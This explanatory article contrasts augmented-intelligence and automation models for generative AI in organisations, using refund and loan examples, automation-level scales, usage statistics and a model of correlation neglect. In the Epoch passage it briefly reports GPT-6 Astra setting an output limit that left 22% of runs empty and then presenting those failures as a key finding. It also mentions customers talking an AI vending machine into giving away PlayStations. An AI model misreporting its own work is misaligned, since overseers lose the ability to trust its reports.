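# Augmented intelligence or automation: two models for deploying generative AI in organisations

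## What it means for AI to assist a decision or to make it

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other material in response to instructions in ordinary language. Organisations can use it in two broad ways. In the augmented-intelligence model, the AI informs, drafts or recommends, and a person makes the decision. In the automation model, the AI makes the decision or carries out the task, and people supervise, handle exceptions or are not involved. A bank might use both models at once, with one AI system that advises loan officers and another that replaces lost cards on its own.

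The two models differ in who decides, who acts and who checks the result. The decider is the one whose judgement settles the outcome. Acting means carrying out the decision, such as by sending the letter or moving the money, and checking can happen before or after the result takes effect. Whether a system counts as augmentation or automation depends mostly on who decides. Payroll software that pays salaries set by a manager is carrying out the manager's decision. If a guard turns away everyone whose name shows up red on a screen, the software has made the decision, even though the guard does all the acting.

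### One refund, four arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop because her $60 kettle arrived cracked, and she attaches a photograph. She is four days past the shop's 30-day limit for returns, but staff may make exceptions for goods that break in transit. The shop has to decide whether to make one for her.

A worker handles the request alone. She reads the message, finds the order, weighs the late days against the photograph, grants the refund and writes back. A team leader may later read a sample of the week's replies.

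With a co-pilot, the worker gets suggestions from a generative AI tool and may use, change or ignore them. The tool drafts a polite refusal that cites the 30-day rule. She looks at the photograph, deletes the draft and grants the refund. The draft might have swayed her on a busier day, but nothing reaches the customer unless she sends it.

An AI agent goes further and carries out several steps of a task itself, such as talking to the customer and issuing the refund. The shop connects the agent to its order records and payment system, lets it settle claims of up to $100, and has it pass anything larger to a person, which is called escalation. The claim for the kettle is under the limit, so the agent settles it within seconds. A supervisor watches the day's refunds on a dashboard and can reverse any of them. She is a human in the loop, someone who can approve, correct or take over the AI's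 work.

Finally, the shop could remove the limit and the dashboard. The agent would then settle every claim, and the shop would learn of a wrong refusal only if the customer complained.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who acts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | Worker | Worker | Team leader, on a sample, afterwards |
| Worker with co-pilot | Worker | Worker | Worker, before the reply goes out |
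| AI agent under supervision | AI up to the limit, a person above it | AI for most claims | Supervisor, mostly afterwards |
| AI agent with no review | AI | AI | Nobody, unless the customer complains |

A co-pilot is augmented intelligence and a supervised agent is automation, but an organisation can easily switch between the two without changing the software. If the shop sets the agent's limit at zero, the agent prepares each refund and waits for a person to approve it. That person then makes the decision, so the arrangement is augmented intelligence again. The agents that settle claims directly are also customer-facing systems, meaning that their output reaches customers without going through an employee first.

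Businesses already use AI for this sort of work. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) noted that automated support for payment and billing problems is common in the traffic it receives from other companies' software.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope that machines would strengthen human judgement is about as old as the hope that they would replace it. W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of picking the right item out of a set of candidates. Machines can amplify a person's power of selection, he reasoned, and so they can amplify intelligence. J. C. R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) described a close partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. Douglas Engelbart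 turned the ambition into a research programme with "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962), and his laboratory went on to build a working system. All of them kept a person at the centre. (Ashby's premise cuts both ways, though. If intelligence is selection, a machine that does the selecting is already most of the way to making the decision.)

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, divided the range between human and computer control into ten levels. At the first level, the person does everything. At the second, the computer offers a set of options; at the third, it narrows them to a few; at the fourth, it suggests one; and at the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at the seventh, it acts and reports afterwards. At the tenth, it decides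 and acts, ignoring the person. The shop's co-pilot is at the fourth level, the agent with a limit of zero at the fifth, and the supervised agent around the seventh.

A single scale of automation can't show that a system does much of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces it with a separate scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The co-pilot for refunds might do nearly all the gathering and analysis, suggest a decision, and leave the payment to the worker. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. A worker with a co-pilot, for example, edits letters instead of writing them, which takes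 a different skill.

Such scales may not predict behaviour well. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, agreed with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that these models may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. They wanted research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. This is a reason to use the levels to describe an arrangement, and to look elsewhere for evidence of how well it works.

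### What generative AI changed

Older automation was mostly designed either to act or to advise. An autopilot, for example, flies the aircraft, while a spell-checker suggests words. A generative model, however, can do both. The same model can draft a refund reply, advise the worker on policy or, given access to the payment system, send the money. Its role depends on the software around it and the permissions somebody grants it, so the organisation chooses that role.

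Usage data from one company's products support this. For the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided by itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in its chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Among conversations using the same class of model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the model alone cannot explain it. Some of the gap may instead reflect who chose each product and what they wanted that day.

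Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to asking whether AI automates or augments work. In *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, they argue that the question often confuses what a technology can do with how businesses respond to it. If AI makes software developers 50% more productive, one firm may hire more of them because each produces more, and another may hire fewer because it needs no more code than before. Employers' accounts also suggest that the effects of AI depend on business decisions. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI.

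### Cases that strain the definitions

Whether an AI assists a decision or makes it depends on whether the person would treat a bad suggestion differently from a good one. Suppose the worker with the co-pilot approves every suggestion without reading it. If the co-pilot had drafted a refusal instead of a refund, she would have sent that too, so her judgement has no effect on the outcome. This is the automation model, even though she formally makes the decision. Courts and regulators have their own tests for decisions that are human only in name.

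Even a diligent worker may not have time to read everything an AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the pipelines. Anthropic was studying itself, and it is an extreme adopter, so few offices will look like this yet. But an employer who gives a worker more output than she has time to read has decided, perhaps without noticing, that some of it will go through unread.

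A single AI ranking can fall under both models, assisting some decisions and making others. Say 400 people apply for a job, an AI ranks them, and the recruiter opens only the top 40 files. The AI has assisted the recruiter in choosing among those 40, but it has made the decision to reject the other 360, because no person will ever see their applications. Narrowing the options to a few is only the third of ten levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the consequences can be serious for the people ruled out. The recruiter could take back some of the decision by reading a few randomly chosen files from the bottom of the list and changing the ranking if any of those candidates are good.

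People and AI can also divide decisions by size. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and separated planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions. An AI classifier attributed the decisions from transcripts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be noise. The shop divides decisions in the same way. Its managers wrote the 30-day rule and the $100 limit, and the agent applies them to the kettle. Whether the managers thereby decided the kettle's case depends on how much judgement the rules left to the agent. They left quite a lot, because the kettle was cracked, the claim was late and the exception was discretionary.

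When AI assists one person, it can also be doing another person's job. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to print a document. The user is trying to operate the printer, while the AI is training somebody to use equipment, which a colleague on the help desk might otherwise have done. In 40% of the conversations they studied, none of the work activities the user was pursuing overlapped with those the AI was performing.

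These cases imply that the label applies to a particular decision about a particular person or thing. A product or department may contain dozens of such decisions and fall under both models.

### Counting automation and augmentation

Published figures on how much AI use is "augmentation" depend heavily on how researchers define it. The most widely used figures come from the Economic Index, which began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues. They used Claude to sort conversations into five modes, which they then divided into two groups.

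Two modes count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user reports the result, typically by pasting in a program's next error message. The other three modes count as augmentation: task iteration (the user and Claude refine a marketing plan together), learning (the user asks how neural networks work) and validation (the user asks Claude to check a database query). In data from December 2024 and January 2025, 57% of conversations were classified as augmentation and 43% as automation.

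Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used data from the same Index and reported 78.7% augmentation, which they take as evidence that AI mostly enhances human work. Their figure is higher largely because they count only directive conversations as automation and put feedback loops, at 32.5%, under augmentation. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, and doing the same here lowers augmentation to roughly half. It would be 46.2% if the 32.5% is a share of all interactions, or about 53% if it is a share of the augmentation group alone. Jadhav and Danve also attribute to Anthropic's research a ratio of augmentation to automation of about four to one, whereas Handa and colleagues published 57 to 43.

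Their sorting has some basis, however, because Anthropic's distinction between a feedback loop and task iteration is slight. In the June 2026 edition, it illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That looks much like the collaborative refining that counts as augmentation when the document is a marketing plan.

By Anthropic's definitions, use of its consumer app, Claude.ai, has stayed close to evenly split between automation and augmentation. Automation led in August 2025, by about 49% to 47%. Anthropic (2026) reported in the January edition that augmentation led again by November, by 52% to 45% (the remainder fitted no mode). Anthropic reported a further slight rise in augmentation for February 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land puts the new share at 53%. The June edition keeps the grouping but uses it to compare users,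 and gives no new overall split.

By contrast, about three-quarters of the traffic that other companies' software sent to Claude through a programming interface was automation in November 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

The Index percentages describe how people talk to Claude, so they do not measure how often organisations choose the automation model or show who made the final decision. Anthropic points out that "Translate this paragraph into French" scores as highly automated although it leaves Claude little to decide. The person who asked will usually read the translation and choose whether to use it, so she is still the decider under the three questions above. Handa and colleagues could not see what users did with the output after the chat, and they suspected that later editing would raise the true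 share of augmentation.

### Two yardsticks

Whether an arrangement works well is a separate matter from what to call it, and here too the answer depends on the comparison. Human augmentation, as a measurement, is how much better a person with AI performs than the same kind of person without it. Synergy is how much better a person with AI performs than the better of the two working alone:

- human augmentation = (person with AI) − (person alone)
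- synergy = (person with AI) − (person alone or AI alone, whichever is better)

Suppose the shop tests 100 refund claims whose right answers it knows. Workers alone get 70 right, the AI alone gets 85, and workers with the AI's advice get 80. Human augmentation is 80 − 70 = +10, so the co-pilot helped the workers. Synergy is 80 − 85 = −5, so the shop would have made five fewer mistakes if it had let the AI decide alone. A vendor of co-pilots could truthfully advertise the +10 without mentioning the −5.

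Synergy can never exceed human augmentation, because its baseline is at least as high. When the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, human augmentation exceeds synergy by the AI's lead, here 15 claims. Otherwise the two measures are equal. A shop that has decided to keep its workers as the decision-makers, and is only considering whether to buy them a co-pilot, needs to know human augmentation. A shop choosing between the co-pilot and the agent also needs to know synergy, because human augmentation can be positive even when the workers make the AI's answers worse.

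## The case for keeping a person as the decider

The official position of both IBM and the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents and lobbies for US doctors, is that a person should decide even where AI alone might make fewer mistakes. The first principle in IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023) is that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. IBM wants people to stay responsible for decisions that AI supports, and it expects the work to leave them "upskilled – not deskilled".

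Since 2018, the American Medical Association (AMA) has used "AI" to mean augmented intelligence because, according to its *Future of Health*, AI tools support human decision-making rather than explicitly replacing it. When the AMA adopted its first AI policy, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with an "irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either alone, a claim of synergy that experiments could test.

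In June 2026, AMA delegates opposed letting AI replace a doctor's review when health insurers decide what care to cover. Texas had already put part of this position into law with a 2025 statute. According to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the statute bars insurers from using AI, even partly, to determine that care is unnecessary. It does not restrict the use of AI to approve care.

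### Bargaining power and who gets to decide

Economists who favour augmentation care more about what happens to the people who used to make the decisions than about the quality of each decision. In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) starts from the fact that most economically valuable knowledge has historically been held in people's heads. Employers who need that knowledge have to pay and listen to the people who have it. Once the knowledge is in software, whoever owns the software can do without the worker. The trap in his title is that people who have lost their bargaining power cannot get it back.

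Brynjolfsson accepts that automation raises productivity, but he thinks the incentives to automate are too strong. Managers can swap a machine into an existing task without rethinking the business, and US tax law favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He concedes that most technologies both augment and replace people, depending on how organisations use them.

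The economist David Autor argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI could let more people make important decisions. Computers made information easier to get, which concentrated decisions among the doctors, lawyers and other professionals who knew how to use it. AI could guide workers with less elite training through some of those decisions. His example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with a further degree who can diagnose and prescribe. The number of nurse practitioners in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Nurses won those powers after a long fight with the American Medical Association, which still wants doctors to lead. People who agree that a human should decide may therefore still disagree about who is qualified to do it.

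Autor has since become more guarded. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, count only technologies that create new kinds of tasks as unambiguously good for workers. They argue that a tool that lets novices do experts' work helps the novices but exposes the experts to competition. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, replies that education does the same, and nobody calls education bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which kind of tool a new technology will be.

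All this gives governments a reason to change taxes or fund training. It gives a single employer much less reason to act, because a bank that automates its lending suffers little of the harm from weaker bargaining power across the economy. The case for a human decider within one workplace rests on four other premises. Suppose a bank's AI drafts an assessment of each small-business loan application, and a loan officer decides.

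### The person knows things the system does not

Autor imagines replacing the fuse box in his old house with the help of a YouTube video, then discovering halfway through that his box differs from the one on screen. An electrician would know what to do next, but he would risk a shock or a fire. A loan officer, like the electrician, can have the knowledge to handle an unusual case. She may know that a café lost money last year because of roadworks outside, which have now finished.

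This justifies the loan officer's role only if she has evidence that the AI lacks, the evidence bears on whether the applicant will repay, and she can tell when it should outweigh the AI's draft. An officer who never meets applicants and reads the same file as the AI has little to add in this respect.

But the bank can often close the gap. It could add a question about roadworks to the form or have the AI interview the applicant. Autor himself describes AI as remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. People may also overrate how hard their own work is to copy. IBM researchers found that people in each role on data science teams thought their own work was too complex to automate but believed AI could more easily take over other people's.

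Brynjolfsson cites a 2018 analysis of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task. The analysis predates generative AI, and its finding is about whole jobs, so the bank could automate the lending decision and still need the officer for her other tasks.

Knowing more doesn't guarantee better decisions. Autor recounts an experiment in which radiologists often overruled the AI's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. He concludes that they needed training in how to use the AI.

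### A person can stop an error before it takes effect

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful. They mention an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations. A tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it is far from perfect, because the expert can catch its mistakes before they affect the outcome. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor even though it can't make a diagnosis.

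At the bank, this means the officer must review the draft before the applicant hears anything. She needs enough time, access to the accounts as well as the AI's summary of them, and the authority to reject the draft. She must also be good at telling bad drafts from sound ones, because otherwise her review can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 assessments wrong. If the officer corrects 30 of those but also overturns 40 of the 950 sound ones, the bank ends up with 60 mistakes instead of 50.

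IBM supplies some of the best evidence against its own position. A European investment bank used AI to remove 30% of its irrelevant money-laundering alerts and to sort the rest by risk. The analysts reviewed the AI's risk assessments carefully at first, but within a few months they were following them blindly. The comparison with a stethoscope breaks down because a stethoscope gives the doctor a sound to interpret, and a risk rating is already an interpretation. IBM describes only one bank and doesn't count what the analysts missed, so experiments on reviewers are a better guide to how common such over-reliance is.

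### A named person can answer for the decision

A café owner whose application fails will want someone to explain why and to correct the decision if the bank got it wrong. The officer can do that only if the owner can identify her, and if she can reconstruct the reasons for the refusal and was free to decide otherwise.

Without those things, naming her only gives the bank someone to blame. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* cites ProPublica's reporting that tools at the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds per claim. That is too little time for a reviewer to be able to give a considered account of the decision.

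Doctors have noticed that having the final say could leave them responsible for a machine's mistakes. In the same document, the AMA strongly opposes creating new liability for physicians who use AI. This is compatible with wanting doctors to decide, since courts can still apply existing law, but it means that keeping a doctor as the decider offers less accountability than it first appears to. A human signature also doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

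### People who keep deciding keep the skill to judge

Autor points out that professionals develop judgement through years of supervised practice. If the AI makes the decisions, that practice stops, and eventually the bank has nobody who could take over or notice that something was wrong. IBM hopes for the opposite, describing an AI that begins as a new employee's tutor, then becomes an adviser, then a peer, and finally an assistant whose mistakes the employee corrects.

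That progression depends on employees doing the difficult part of the work themselves often enough to stay good at it, and learning how their decisions turned out. Doctors are unsure whether this will happen. More than 80% of US physicians now use AI professionally, double the share in 2023, according to the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. This year the association expanded its survey to cover fears of losing skills.

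But some skills may not be worth keeping. London's cab drivers spent years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps made that knowledge unnecessary. If the AI is dependable enough, losing the ability to assess a loan by hand might matter no more than losing the ability to do long division. The bank still needs the skill, though, for as long as it relies on the officer to catch errors. The premise about keeping skills therefore depends largely on the one about stopping errors, and a bank that no longer needs the officer to check for them can mostly ignore the loss of skill.

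People can lose skills even when they keep the right to decide. An officer who edits AI drafts all day still decides every case, but she may never again work out an assessment from a set of accounts herself.

### Six conditions for genuine augmentation

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a whitepaper from a workshop of academics, businesses and regulators, propose a stricter definition of augmentation. For them it isn't enough that a person makes the decision. The whole workflow has to meet six conditions:

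1. Durable net value. The gain must remain after the organisation counts the time people spend on checking, exceptions and repairs, and the mental burden this puts on them. Otherwise the apparent productivity may just be work that has moved to somebody else.
2. Meaningful human control. People need the competence, time, information and authority to detect errors and override the AI, and they must be able to carry on when it is unavailable. Otherwise their approval becomes a ceremony.
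3. Clear accountability and recovery. The organisation must give specific people authority over decisions, record where outputs came from, and set out procedures for escalation and fallback. This guards against errors that nobody owns, and against rare cases or outages that bring the work to a halt.
4. Deepening learning. Workers must still have chances to develop expertise and take on responsibility. The danger is that they come to depend on the AI's output.
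5. Career pathways. Entry-level jobs and routes to promotion must survive or expand. If junior roles disappear, nobody can work their way up.
6. Job purpose. The new arrangement should add to workers' motivation and control over their work. It fails if the AI takes the tasks people like and leaves them the ones they don't.

An organisation can check the first three at launch and at regular reviews. The last three require it to follow its workers over time.

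These six conditions are a definition, so no experiment shows that workflows meeting all of them perform better. But applying them shows the limits of the usual figures. In Singapore, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher worker productivity, but Wu and colleagues note that the statistics omit the full costs of checking and repair, so even the first condition remains unproven there. The sixth condition seems to fit least well with the others, because a person in a dull job can still make good decisions. Learning and careers affect decisions more directly, as they will at the bank.

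### A loan desk at launch and three years later

Suppose an assessment used to take an officer three hours. With the AI's draft, she spends an hour checking it and, on average, another 20 minutes on exceptions and repairs. This saves the bank 100 minutes per application, and the officers don't find the work more tiring, so the arrangement meets the first condition. It meets the second because each officer has a decade's experience, sees the full accounts, can reject any draft and can still write an assessment by hand if the system goes down. The bank meets the third by putting an officer's name on each decision, keeping both the draft and her changes, and sending disputed cases to the credit manager.

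The bank used to hire trainees to prepare simple assessments. The AI now does that, so the bank no longer hires trainees, which closes that career path. The officers enjoyed analysing businesses, but they now rarely do it from scratch and learn little about new industries. They spend their days checking drafts and telephoning people the bank has turned down.

After three years, several of the experienced officers have retired. Their replacements come from other departments and have never written an assessment. One of them gets a draft that counts a one-off insurance payout as regular income. She has the accounts, and the same hour and authority as her predecessor, but she doesn't know what to look for and approves the loan. The bank now fails the second condition as well, though its procedure hasn't changed. This is why Wu and colleagues regard learning and career paths as prerequisites for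 control.

The bank could have kept its trainees and had them write every fifth assessment before anyone opened the AI's draft. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that survey researchers design the first protocols and coding themselves, partly because an AI's version would anchor their thinking and partly because juniors need the practice. At the bank this would cut the average saving from 100 minutes to 80, before counting the trainees' wages, so a manager who looks only at this year's figures will be tempted to skip it.

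### Co-pilots that fail the test

People who hold this position must therefore reject some products and deployments that vendors sell as co-pilots. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance, both of which keep a person beside the aircraft. The first uses cameras on a worker's hard hat to direct every step, so an untrained person can do the job but has little to decide. The second takes a trained technician's photographs and notes, asks questions and recommends tests, leaving much of the decision-making to the technician.

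An employer can also undermine a good co-pilot by giving staff too little time to check its drafts. At 80 minutes per application, a loan officer can process six in an eight-hour day. If the bank raises her target to 20, its productivity figures will look excellent, but she will have only 24 minutes for each application and will have to skip most of her checking.

IBM applies a similar standard to one of its clients, a European bank that used AI to reduce false fraud alerts. The clerks had fewer pointless alerts to review, but they still felt overwhelmed and missed significant amounts of fraud. IBM concluded that the AI had not augmented their intelligence, because they had not become better at detecting fraud. Its remedy was to let the AI make some decisions alone, since only 0.1% of the alerts mattered and the clerks were very unlikely to spot them. IBM calls it a paradox that letting AI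 decide alone may sometimes augment human performance, by freeing people for cases where they do better.

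## The case for letting the AI decide alone

Supporters of the automation model think that cases like IBM's fraud alerts, where people add little to the AI's decision, are common and becoming more so. They argue, as people did long before generative AI, that having a person decide every case costs money and keeps customers waiting, and that two people given the same facts often disagree. A newer argument is that, once an AI is good enough, a person who weighs its advice badly makes its decisions less accurate, even if she takes her time, reads everything and knows things the AI doesn't.

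### Speed, cost and consistency

The loan officer who checks the AI's drafts spends 80 minutes on each application. If the AI takes five minutes to write a draft, doubling its speed would only cut the total from 85 minutes to 82.5. An application that arrives on Friday evening also has to wait for her until Monday, while an AI that decides alone could answer the same evening. If applications doubled, the bank could buy more computing power instead of hiring and training more officers.

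The gap in cost can be wider still. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than for the previous version. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) At those prices, the bank would pay $1.60 for an AI to read 100,000 tokens of accounts and write 20,000 tokens of analysis, compared with $60 for eighty minutes of work by an officer on $45 an hour.

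The best models can take much longer and cost much more on hard problems. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the tests behind one index of AI ability, and needed more than four minutes to produce its first words. A loan applicant won't mind waiting 45 minutes, but a shopper asking about a cracked kettle will leave the chat. The shop would need a smaller, quicker model and would have to accept that model's mistakes. A business case that assumes the flagship's accuracy at the smaller model's speed is therefore unrealistic.

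The delays are shrinking, though. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

Consistency matters most to the people whose cases are at stake. Two cafés with nearly identical accounts may get different answers because one application reached a cautious officer and the other a generous one. One AI with one set of instructions is less likely to treat them differently, just as an AI interviewer can ask every job applicant the same questions. The bank can also test the AI on a thousand old applications whose outcomes it knows before trusting it with new ones. If the bank finds a fault, it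 can correct the fault for all future applications at once, which is hard to do with 40 officers.

However, generative AI is less consistent than payroll software. It can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers who measure its accuracy may ask each question dozens of times. Consistency can also do damage when the AI repeats a mistake. If one officer in 40 counts insurance payouts as regular income, the bank makes a few bad loans, but an AI that does so can misjudge every applicant who has had a payout until somebody notices the pattern.

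### How much paid work AI can finish by itself

Speed and low cost matter little if the work isn't good enough to use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI's work meets that standard on real freelance jobs, and its results have changed quickly. It includes 240 projects, among them product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

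An AI agent receives the brief and files and must produce the finished work without help. Trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

In October 2025 the best agent finished 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by the following summer, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The choice of model matters a great deal, since Anthropic lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and its own Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%.

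Better models explain only part of the rise. For its summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI that criticised the work, as a demanding client would, until it approved the work or the budget ran out. An employer can copy this setup, so the improvement is real, but a firm that only buys access to the model shouldn't expect the same results.

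With a pass rate of 41.3%, a design studio that sent the agent's output straight to clients would still deliver unacceptable work more often than not. The studio also couldn't rely on another AI to pick out the good work, at least with last summer's models. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model meant to underlie it was a crude, untextured shape. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the problem, but an AI judge that struggles with design software may not open the file at all.

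Failed attempts also reduce the savings. Suppose the studio tries the AI first and hires a freelancer when it fails. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If an attempt costs that much and succeeds 41.3% of the time, trying the AI first saves money only when a freelancer would charge more than about $363 (150 ÷ 0.413). The median job in the index costs $200. If an attempt costs $50, which was the cap for the other models, the break-even price falls to about $121. Both figures leave out the wages of whoever checks the work.

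The index shows little about customer service, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people. They also left out physical work and work whose results take time to appear. They did not test freelancers who use AI, so a firm can learn from the index how often the AI can do the whole job, but not whether a professional with the same AI would do it better.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, ran a similar test on their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the criteria the researchers would apply to an employee. The researchers count this as failure because they would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a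 key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Many offices will probably automate work in the same way, leaving a task to people while the AI can do only 65% or 90% of it acceptably, then handing it over quite suddenly.

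It may be hard to tell which tasks are ready to be left to the AI alone. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, although most jobs involve more than that. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. A manager who can't describe where the AI fails can't easily write a rule that sends those cases to a person.

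### How good advice can lead to a worse decision

None of this shows that a person makes the AI's decisions worse, but she can, for example by counting the same evidence twice.

A loan officer starts out undecided about lending to a café. She and the AI both see that it lost money last year, which makes the odds 3 to 1 against lending. Only she knows that the roadworks that caused the loss have finished, which multiplies the odds in the café's favour by four. Together, these facts favour the loan by 4 to 3. The AI, which knows only about the loss, recommends refusal, and she treats this as a second, independent warning. She has now counted the loss twice, which makes the odds 9 to 4 against, so she refuses a loan that she would have granted without any advice.

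Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it does enough harm that the person or the AI should decide alone. They consider a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the outset. The person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and four quantities determine how well they do:

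- τH is the person's capability, meaning how informative her evidence is in total.
- τA is the AI's capability, on the same scale.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It runs from 0 (everything the AI has is new to her) to 1 (nothing is).
- Trust is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, compared with the weight she ought to give it on her own view of the overlap. Full trust is 1.

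Each party adds up its evidence and answers yes if the total is above zero. When the right answer is yes, the total averages τ, but luck spreads it around that average with a standard deviation of √(2τ). Zero is therefore τ/√(2τ), or √(τ/2), standard deviations below the average. The chance of landing on the right side of zero is

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ is the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. Φ(0) is 50%, a coin toss, and Φ(1) is about 84%.

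A person who trusts the AI fully and treats its evidence as independent simply adds its total to hers. The combined total averages τH + τA. If the evidence really were independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would be 2τH + 2τA. But shared evidence pushes both totals in the same direction, so that a misleading fact misleads twice, and this adds 4λτA to the variance. Her accuracy with the AI is

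accuracy with AI = Φ((τH + τA) / √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA)))

Double-counting leaves the average alone and makes the total noisier. Whether advice helps depends on whether the AI's new evidence is worth the extra noise. Comparing the formulas gives two thresholds at full trust:

- The AI's advice improves the person's accuracy if τA is above (2λ − 1)τH.
- The AI alone is more accurate than the person with AI if τA is above τH(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ).

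If the overlap is a half or less, the lower threshold is zero or negative, so even a weak AI helps. As the overlap grows, the thresholds move closer together, and at complete overlap they meet at τH. The person with AI is then never the most accurate option, and the bank should use either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate.

### Three versions of the loan desk

If the officer has a capability of 1, she is right 76.0% of the time by herself. The table shows how she does with three AIs. The last column is for a person who knows exactly how much evidence she shares with the AI and weights both totals accordingly.

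| Overlap (λ) | AI's capability (τA) | Officer alone | AI alone | Officer with AI, full trust | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 76.0% | 67.3% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.0% |

With the weak AI, nine-tenths of the advice repeats what the officer already knows. The AI would need a capability of 0.8 to be worth consulting but has only 0.4, so consulting it lowers her accuracy to 75.2%. The bank gets eight or nine more wrong decisions in every thousand than if she had decided alone.

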